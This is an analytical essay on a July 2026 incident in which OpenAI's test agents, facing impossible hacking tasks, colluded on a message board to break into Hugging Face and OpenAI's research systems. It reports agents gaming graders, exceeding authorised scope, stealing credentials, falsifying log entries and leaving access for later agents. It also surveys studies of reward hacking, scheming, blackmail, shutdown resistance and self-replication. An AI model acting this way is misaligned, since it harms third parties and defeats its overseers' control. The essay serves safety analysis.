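Suppose two agents must each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Whatever the other agent does, each would score higher by not helping. But if they are certain to make the same choice, helping gets them 3 points each and refusing gets them 1. If they make the same choice with probability *q*, the average scores are:

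- helping: 3*q*
- not helping: *q* + 5(1 − *q*)

Helping is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

The July agents were copies, but they had different tasks, budgets and histories, and they made different choices. For example, 49903 abandoned an experiment that others carried out. The agents wrote about helping "peers" and "the collective", but in the reasoning METR quotes, none of them argued that its copies would make the same choice it did. Being copies may have made it easier for them to understand and trust one another without that argument.

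*Liquid intelligence* also considers whether the agents were kind to one another because developers had trained them to share human values. It rejects this explanation because the agents didn't extend the same cooperation to the people running the company.

The third explanation is conformity, which Gizmodo's headline describes as groupthink and peer pressure. Some of the agents' reasoning supports this. One agent kept attacking Hugging Face partly because its peers were doing it. Another paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this second case to show that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

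But the rush to join the attack isn't clear evidence of conformity. Agents joined after one of them had posted a method that worked, so they had a practical reason to think Hugging Face was now the best lead. Independent agents with the same information might have switched too.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, proposes that the agents cared only about satisfying the grader. This would explain why they ignored the harm to Hugging Face, but not why an agent would risk its own grade to improve another agent's.

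Training is the best-supported of these explanations because OpenAI found the habit developing there before the incident. The others could still have contributed, and separating them would take experiments. For example, researchers could replace some of the agents with ones based on another company's model. If the mixed group cooperated just as readily, being copies of the same model would probably not be the main reason.

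### Did being in a group make them behave worse?

Agents can behave worse in a team even when nobody pressures them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

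Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the programs built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the other two. But when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

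In the sepsis task, teams were less safe than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Programmers kept to their own part of the work, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the recommender task.

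Diffusion of responsibility could help explain why almost none of the July agents considered warning a person, and why some thought reporting wasn't their job.

The study is less useful for explaining the attack, because its teams were doing authorised work and failed to prevent harm, whereas the July agents caused harm themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models. The closest equivalent test would give the July agents the same impossible tasks with no way to communicate, but nobody has published one. Some serious misbehaviour, such as the two independent takeovers of sandbox machines on 9 July, didn't require the group.

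Srinivasan and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion means that agents cooperate in ways people don't want. The July incident involved a lot of collusion, and some miscoordination and conflict when agents overwrote one another's work. Making agents better at working together would reduce miscoordination and conflict but could make collusion more dangerous.

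The study's most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and give the team a written safety specification. Group chats and having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The July agents had a group chat and assigned owners to many tasks, but METR describes no agent in charge of safety. The veto that stopped one agent from emailing a stranger suggests that the agents might sometimes have listened to an agent in that role.

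### How much did the group achieve?

OpenAI calls the attackers an "automated agent collective", the first known to act without authorisation. The word "collective" is fair because the agents shared tools, divided up work and sometimes put the group first. But it would be misleading if it suggested a single mind with a plan, since OpenAI says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

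OpenAI's technical report also says the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That is true of many steps in the break-in, but the agents were trying to pass their tests, and the attack didn't help them do that.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The strongest example is the experiment with scripts that reported on the scorer. A lone agent could not have learned from its own script, because its run would have been over. METR's other examples are less certain. For instance, agents built easier versions of many of their target programs and got them into the package service's storage, but METR never saw the agents get the service to use one. METR also says it's hard to know how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

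Individual agents made some of the most important discoveries at Hugging Face, including the exposed credentials. The group made those discoveries much more useful, because other agents could copy a method as soon as it appeared on the board, and hundreds could look for the next step at once.

By 13 July, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. METR doesn't know whether they would have succeeded with more time, because many of their runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July.

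## Did the agents copy themselves, resist shutdown or escape human reach?

Neither OpenAI nor METR describes any agent copying its own model, paying for computers or trying to stop people from ending its run. OpenAI was running all the agents, so it could end them by turning off the models, and it did so in late July. But the agents left behind stolen keys, administrator accounts and notes, and on 19 July other agents used some of these to regain control of one of OpenAI's own services.

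### What does an AI system need in order to replicate?

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, divide autonomous replication into four abilities. An AI system must obtain resources such as computers, get its own weights, install itself on a new machine and keep running there for a long time. A system that can do all four is much harder to stop than an ordinary agent. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that people can't contain it at a single point because they have to disable every copy.

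### How close have laboratory tests come?

The first well-known tests are now mainly of historical interest. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The group connected the model to a program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and concluded that it was ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Later that year, ARC Evals gave four agents twelve tasks related to replication, and they completed only the easiest ones. The models hadn't been trained for these tasks, so they might have done better with more preparation.

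In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an openly available Meta model had copied itself in 5 of 10 trials and one from Alibaba in 9 of 10. In a 2025 follow-up that Air and colleagues summarise, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70% of the time. The main criticism is that the researchers gave the models direct access to the machine where the copy would run, so the models had to copy files and start software but didn't have to break in anywhere.

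RepliBench, introduced in 2025, covers more of the process, with 86 tasks in 20 groups. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on it and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating, although the models could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. But RepliBench scores each task separately, so it can't show whether a model could complete the whole process. The models tested are also long out of date.

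Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested resistance to shutdown in 2025. It gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would soon shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions said to allow it, and in the worst case this happened in 97% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This suggests the models resisted shutdown to finish the task rather than to preserve themselves.

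#### The 2026 results

In Palisade's newer study, Air and colleagues tested hacking and copying together. They used a single prompt to tell an agent to break into another machine, find login details and install a working copy of a model there. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on one data-centre chip, managed this in 16 of 48 runs (33%). In a longer demonstration, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with nobody intervening. Each new copy launched the next attack, and each attack exploited a different kind of weakness.

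Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But Claude was installing a Qwen model, not itself. A model that a company hosts on its own servers can't simply copy its weights, because it has no access to them.

The targets were easy, each with a single weakness and no defences. The success rates also leave out runs in which a model refused. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in nine of the rest, so its success rate is 19% if refusals are excluded and 7% if they are counted. The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the study measures whether they can and gives little evidence of whether they would try without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had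 access to a cluster.

In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether models could replicate without a data centre. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the company linked 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a page of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

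Anthropic also tested whether models could spread between eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used to read its logs after the July attack, reached all eight in four of five trials. The devices had a debugging port with no password, so Anthropic treats this result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps and that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process.

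Anthropic has warned that cheap, freely available AI models may be months away from spreading between household gadgets on their own (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). It says such a system "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as arguing that a rogue AI will soon be impossible to shut down because it could spread to thousands of computers. Watkins, an expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers replication less urgent for now than ordinary threats such as ransomware and stolen credentials.

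The new results support Ladish's view of where AI capabilities are heading, since models can now do in one run what RepliBench tested as separate tasks. They don't yet support his view on shutdown. Nobody in Palisade's study was trying to find and remove the copies, so it provides little evidence about whether they could survive a determined effort to do so.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer treats it as a capability that triggers its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't affect releases.

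### Did the July agents do any of this?

The agents had some of what replication requires, but used it for other purposes.

| Ability | What the agents did | What neither OpenAI nor METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| Getting model weights | Took source code, private datasets and many credentials | Copying the weights of any OpenAI model |
| Getting computers | Took over machines at Hugging Face, a Modal customer's container and parts of OpenAI's research systems | Buying or renting computers |
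| Installing themselves | Left small programs that carried out commands or posted automatic messages | Running a copy of their model on a machine they had taken over |
| Surviving removal | Created accounts, stored keys and backed up notes | Moving elsewhere to avoid a shutdown |

METR says nothing about agents copying weights or resisting shutdown, but this is only weak evidence that neither happened. None of its twelve searches of the transcripts looked for either behavior, and its investigation stopped at 13 July. OpenAI's silence is stronger evidence, because its report runs to the end of July and lists the agents' actions in detail, including many that failed. A theft of weights would be a serious omission from that report, though the report doesn't explicitly rule one out.

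The agents also had little reason to copy themselves. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI would score, and a copy on someone else's server couldn't have submitted an answer for them. If they needed help, they could ask hundreds of other agents on the message board. So the fact that they didn't copy themselves is weak evidence of what they would do if doing so helped them finish a task.

The agents did try to make their work outlast them. They occasionally lost recent memories when their sandboxes reset, but their messages on the board survived, and some agents seem to have begun backing up their notes there. METR describes one agent that found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Two others had planted an altered file in the package service, and each promised to monitor the file and restore it if necessary, so that it would survive if one of them crashed. This is compatible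 with other agents' willingness to end their own runs for the group, since in both cases the agents were protecting a project.

### What did persist?

On 26 June, agents being tested on ExploitGym found a flaw in the package service that gave them administrator access. They created two administrator accounts and later installed add-ons that let them keep running commands on the service. OpenAI found the accounts and add-ons after the service failed in early July, and the rebuilt copy didn't have them.

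The agents then did something similar to the rebuilt copy. On 9 July they obtained access tokens that would last a year, but they couldn't turn these into administrator access. On 13 July, as the attack on Hugging Face was ending, they stole the key the service used to sign its login tokens, which let them forge administrator credentials whenever they wanted. They also sent a signing key to an outside site.

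OpenAI didn't notice, and it kept running hacking tests. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found the stolen key in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read. Earlier agents had left it there, along with what was needed to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. The new agents used the same method to become administrators too. OpenAI says they ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra model.

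This did not require any agent to survive the six days in between, because OpenAI supplied the new agents itself and the old ones had left them the means to get in. Stopping a run therefore did not undo what its agents had achieved. Later agents also picked up habits from the message board. METR found that a later wave discovered it after 13 July and began signing messages as the earlier agents had.

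#### The takeover of OpenAI's own systems

On the same day, agents went much further into OpenAI's research network. The company's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and most of the known damage came after that. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring.

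Just before 16:00, agents gained full control of a machine that the package service ran on by exploiting a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system. They also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and opened public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research network to the internet. At 17:11, the programs and storage that the agents had created in the cluster were deleted. OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff deleted them or the agents were cleaning up after themselves.

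This is the closest the agents came to a rogue deployment. They had unapproved administrator access inside the company, and for most of a week nobody there knew about it. But there is no report of them using OpenAI's chips to start unmonitored copies of a model. At least one agent was still working on its test, and at 17:34 it captured its flag in the way the benchmark's designers intended. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs three minutes later.

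### Did people lose the ability to stop them?

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents but decided not to. On 27 June, the day after agents first became administrators of the package service, a monitoring tool flagged one of them scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into other systems, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings OpenAI failed to act on, along with the sighting of the message board in late May.

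The run continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI then found clear evidence of a break-in and took the service offline. But the leaders handling the response hadn't heard what staff had learned about the message board on 27 June.

OpenAI's repairs fixed the flaw it knew about, and at first they worked. Agents tried three times on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, and each attempt failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the next day, which gave a large number of persistent agents another chance to find an undiscovered flaw. The earliest runs in METR's collection began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and about three hours later agents were on the internet again by a different route.

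#### The unexplained stop on 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack had stopped by early that day. They had started in at least two batches at different times, and METR saw no sign that they expected to run out of budget together. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but it doesn't know what that process was and didn't examine the ends of these transcripts.

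Ending runs sharply reduced the agents' activity but didn't stop the attack. The remaining agents still had the credentials and methods that others had posted, and they went on to download Hugging Face's source code without the coordinators.

When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, the agents METR quotes reacted mildly. One concluded that a server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another found that a token had expired and also chose to wait. A third posted on the message board that its Hugging Face credential no longer worked. None of them wrote about people trying to stop them, so we can't infer from their reactions how they would have responded to a shutdown they recognised. By then, other agents had already turned back to OpenAI's package service.

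#### The shutdown from 19 to 29 July

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the early hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, shut down six of their programs and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. That day it also blocked new ExploitGym runs and cut most of the research network's access to the internet.

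By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and they had locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI seems to have lost track of this version, and doesn't suggest that it had hidden itself. Losing track of a model would be a serious problem if the company ever had to shut down one that was trying to keep running.

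#### Unnoticed or unstoppable?

The agents went unnoticed for long periods, but there is no evidence that they could not be stopped. Ending their runs and revoking their credentials both worked, and no agent is known to have resisted shutdown. OpenAI could therefore have stopped its agents sooner, on 27 June, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

After OpenAI found a break-in and repaired the service, it still failed to keep the next agents off the internet for even a day. The UN panel's definition of loss of control includes a failure to constrain an AI system reliably, so there is a fair argument that the incident meets it. The incident does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

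Bouke offers a way to see why noticing isn't enough. In his model, every attempt an agent makes has a chance *e* of causing an effect outside its permitted scope, *s* of completing the task properly, *g* of giving up safely and *d* of a monitor ending the run. If those chances stay constant and there is no limit on attempts, the probability that the run ends with an out-of-scope effect is:

*e* / (*e* + *s* + *g* + *d*)

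An agent with an impossible task can't complete it, so *s* is zero. If the agent also never gives up, *g* is zero, and only the monitor can stop it. If the monitor never ends a run, the probability that the agent eventually goes out of scope is 100%, however small *e* is. If each attempt instead has a 1% chance of going out of scope and a 4% chance of being stopped (both invented figures), that probability falls to 20%.

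Monitoring without intervention adds nothing to *d*. This was the case after 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw what the agents were doing and let them continue.

### Would the new monitoring have caught them?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But the breach began at about 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert a day earlier could still have come after the agents reached the internet and broke into the Modal customer's container. OpenAI doesn't say more exactly when the alert would have come.

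The claim also relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents had done. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the monitor either. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a hundred, 30,000 runs would produce 300 false alarms, and tired staff might start dismissing genuine alerts.

Someone would also have had to act on an alert, which OpenAI's new rules address more directly than the monitor does. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and tools to halt them across the company "quickly and conclusively". If staff had followed the 30-minute rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:35, roughly two hours before the agents read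 the 956 secrets.

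## Does the incident bear out earlier laboratory tests of misbehaviour?

For a year and a half before July 2026, researchers reported that AI models cheated, lied and committed sabotage in laboratory tests. Critics replied that the researchers had often set up the tests in ways that encouraged this. Nobody staged the July incident to see whether agents would misbehave, so it's a useful check on both claims. It best fits the experiments on cheating at very hard tasks, and has little to do with the better-known ones on scheming and blackmail.

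### Cheating on hopeless tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program, and the scoring software compared the output with a correct answer. o3 found the answer the software had already worked out and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so its program seemed to run almost instantly.

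How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggests that the tasks in the second set may have been harder, or that being able to see the scoring code may have made o3 more likely to cheat. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat was what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time.

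METR also added instructions to one of the tasks and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
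| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between rows could be due to chance. But o3 planned to cheat in most runs whatever METR told it. The July agents similarly looked for ways around a rule they had read and understood.

At the time, METR called the cheating "relatively benign (if annoying)" and thought that situations in which it could do substantial harm were "rather contrived". That was reasonable for o3, whose cheating usually produced programs that obviously didn't work, but a year later, models that also cheated could break into other companies' systems.

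In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. They took existing coding benchmarks and changed the automated tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. They told models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On short programming puzzles with one wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. On puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut its cheating from 92% to 1%, but on the project tasks a strict prompt cut it only from 66% to 54%. The July tasks were more like the project tasks, so a firmer instruction might not have helped much.

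Letting models flag a task for a person and end the run helped more. GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory project tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This is the best experimental support for Lemieux and Abouzeid's recommendation to give agents an approved way to stop. Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. They allowed at most ten submissions, whereas some of the July agents ran for days.

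METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came closest to forecasting the incident. METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding about their conduct, which was that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of tasks, in which agents had to recreate a program without seeing its source code. OpenAI later found a case in its own training records of an agent cheating on a similar task.

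METR then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two July models, before its release. According to Rogero, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same set of software tasks. On one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. METR published these results on 26 June, the day agents at OpenAI first became administrators of the package service.

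### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in training could start misbehaving in other ways. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Rogero writes that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

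The researchers found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable made it less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Rogero notes that this remedy has known gaps and that researchers have a poor understanding of why it works.

The July incident fits part of this finding. OpenAI's records show that cheating and probing off-limits systems both became more common during training, and the July agents did both on a much larger scale. They also extended this behaviour from the scoring software to other people's computers.

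But Anthropic's more alarming result was that the model seemed to become untrustworthy in general. METR found no July agent that tampered with its records out of hostility to OpenAI. In the cases it saw, the agents did it to fool the scorer. The agents may have just applied a habit from training to bigger targets.

It's also unclear whether training caused the behaviour. Rogero writes that OpenAI trained its models while they were successfully hacking its internal systems, "reinforcing cooperative exploit-seeking". OpenAI says only that its rewards may have contributed. In its laboratory tests, Anthropic was able to change the rewards and observe the effect, but nobody has published a similar experiment for the July models.

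Another experiment fits the agents' reasoning more closely. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, published on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Researchers gave o3 extra training to change its beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward, then tested which it followed when the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Most of the July agents already had a flag that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader was stricter.

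### Scheming and blackmail

The experiments that attracted the most attention before 2026 instead tested what a model does when its goals conflict with those of the people in charge.

Apollo Research published one of the best-known studies in December 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apollo gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve this "at all costs". The model then came across information suggesting that its developers wanted something different. It could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and sometimes it did.

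In another of Apollo's tests, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics research learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of questions right. It then did worse on the questions, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. Apollo concluded that five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could recognise scheming as a workable strategy and would readily use it.

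Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" followed in June 2025 and put 16 models from several companies into simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from emails that an employee who might block its goal was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports that models also lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal corporate secrets. Anthropic's researchers argued that the similar results across companies pointed to "a more fundamental risk" rather than a quirk of one developer's methods.

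We learn very little about either study from the July incident, which gives no good reason to believe the blackmail results more or less than before. Nobody threatened to replace the agents or change their goals, and no employee was preventing them from getting a passing score. Some agents gave up their own runs to help others, so they didn't always protect themselves, but they had little to lose.

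METR drew a similar distinction in its May report, giving little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That still seems right after July, although some agents collected access they had no clear use for.

### Do the critics' objections still hold?

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think AI researchers studying scheming risk making mistakes similar to those made in the 1960s and 1970s by researchers who tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many researchers took such moments as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues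 don't dismiss the danger of scheming, but they want better evidence about it.

#### Contrived scenarios

If a researcher writes a story in which blackmail is the only way to succeed, the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone elsewhere. Fortune reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this, writing that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer more options. A LessWrong post published the same day, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, defended such tests anyway.

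No one scripted the situation the July agents faced. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake, Hugging Face's users had actually left their credentials exposed, and the damage was real. Yet an agent with an impossible task faced almost the same choice as Anthropic's models, which was to fail or break the rules. An ordinary mistake in a benchmark can therefore create a choice that looked artificial in 2025. This counters the objection that only a carefully designed story can produce serious misconduct. It doesn't show how often such situations occur, and OpenAI's tests were unusual in other ways.

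#### Leading prompts

Apollo told its models to pursue their goals at all costs, so the models may simply have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare some scheming tests to telling a model to recommend one dessert, then giving it information that another is better. The conflict is much the same, but nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between two desserts.

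The July instructions, by contrast, limited agents to one vulnerability in one target, so obedience can't explain why the first agents targeted Hugging Face. Later agents did receive leading prompts, but those prompts came from one another.

OpenAI had also trained the internal research model to be persistent, which may have had some of the same effect as telling it to succeed no matter what. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions, so outsiders can't check whether anything else in them encouraged the agents to misbehave.

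#### Models that suspect a test

A model that realises it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a game. METR raised the second possibility in 2025, particularly for hacking tasks, where finding an unexpected way in could seem like part of the challenge. METR also admitted that o3 could probably tell the Alzheimer's story was made up.

The July agents knew they were in a test and thought constantly about how it would be scored. But in the transcripts METR checked, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact". So these agents weren't just acting out a scenario they believed was fictional.

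We still don't know what the models would have done if nobody had been scoring them, but there is some evidence that models cheat outside tests too. Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which searched records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found both often, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. That is worrying, but lying about whether code works is much less serious than breaking into a company.

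#### Anecdotes without controls

Summerfield and colleagues cite a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

The July incident is much better documented. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and could count how many agents did various things, but they had no control group. They collected transcripts from agents that had used the message board, so they couldn't compare them with similar agents that never saw it.

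The best available comparison is between solved and unsolved tasks. Agents discussed unsolved tasks on the board far more often, but those tasks may also differ in other ways, such as how long agents spent on them. The two models are also hard to compare. Nearly all the agents involved ran on the research model, but METR doesn't report how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. The research model may have been more likely to attack, or OpenAI may just have launched more agents on it.

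The laboratory tests are stronger in that they allowed comparisons. Zhong and colleagues could add a way to stop, keep everything else the same and measure the difference. METR could compare o3 with people who had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks. It knew of only one person who had cheated in the way the models did, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Since the incident, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) has tested the agents' first decision against matched controls.

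Laboratory researchers can also make cheating easier to identify. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises the common practice of having one AI model check another's reasoning for cheating afterwards. METR had to work this way in August because it had so much to read. When Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on known cases of cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89% on short puzzles but only 42 to 65% on larger projects. ImpossibleBench itself needs no judge, because a pass proves that the model cheated.

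#### Language that assumes a mind

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm when a simpler explanation would do. For example, Nim, a chimpanzee taught to sign, may have just kept signing until somebody fed him, which they liken to reward hacking.

Reward hacking is also the simplest explanation of the July attack, but it isn't reassuring. If the chimpanzee Nim was only signing to get food, there was no ape language to explain, whereas the July agents did real damage even if they were only trying to get a high score.

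The agents' behaviour is also hard to explain without mentioning beliefs, because they kept attacking to satisfy a judge that didn't exist. We can call their expectation of a judge a belief, meaning information that guides what an agent does, without assuming they were conscious.

### What nobody had tested for

Some commentators thought little about the incident was new. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. Other models had already searched for answers online. Rogero describes 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a benchmark's answer key, succeeding in two. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some commands that agents were using to cheat, the agents tried others.

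Digital Spirits does accept that the incident was new in one respect, because OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. The agents also went further in tampering with records than those in earlier cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of earlier cases, includes 25 in which agents both overstepped their limits and deceived someone. No agent in those 25 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The July agents didn't manage to erase their transcripts either, as far as METR could tell, but dozens of them falsified new entries.

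The biggest surprise was how many agents worked together. The experiments described above tested models one at a time, so they gave no reason to expect that 1,200 agents would exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, or that some would give up their own chances to help the rest. Researchers had already written about AI agents colluding, however, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes since May.

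Some of what happened on the board also depended on several agents interacting, which would be hard to see in a test of one agent. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent set up its own mailbox because the main board had become too crowded. This time others copied it, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

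This may not be unique to OpenAI's models. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to make use of this kind of cooperation. In the experiment, which was prompted partly by the incident, a group of agents worked on a research problem that people had assigned to them.

### Could tests of single agents have caught it?

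METR's tests of single agents had already caught part of this misbehaviour. Its June results showed that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when a task was hard. METR had not published a similar evaluation of the internal research model, which did most of the damage.

Such tests are less useful for predicting what a group will do. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems (an invented figure). A researcher who tested 100 agents, each working alone, would see no break-in about 90% of the time. With 700 agents, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. Usually no more than two will get in if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, the others can copy a successful method and hundreds may soon get in.

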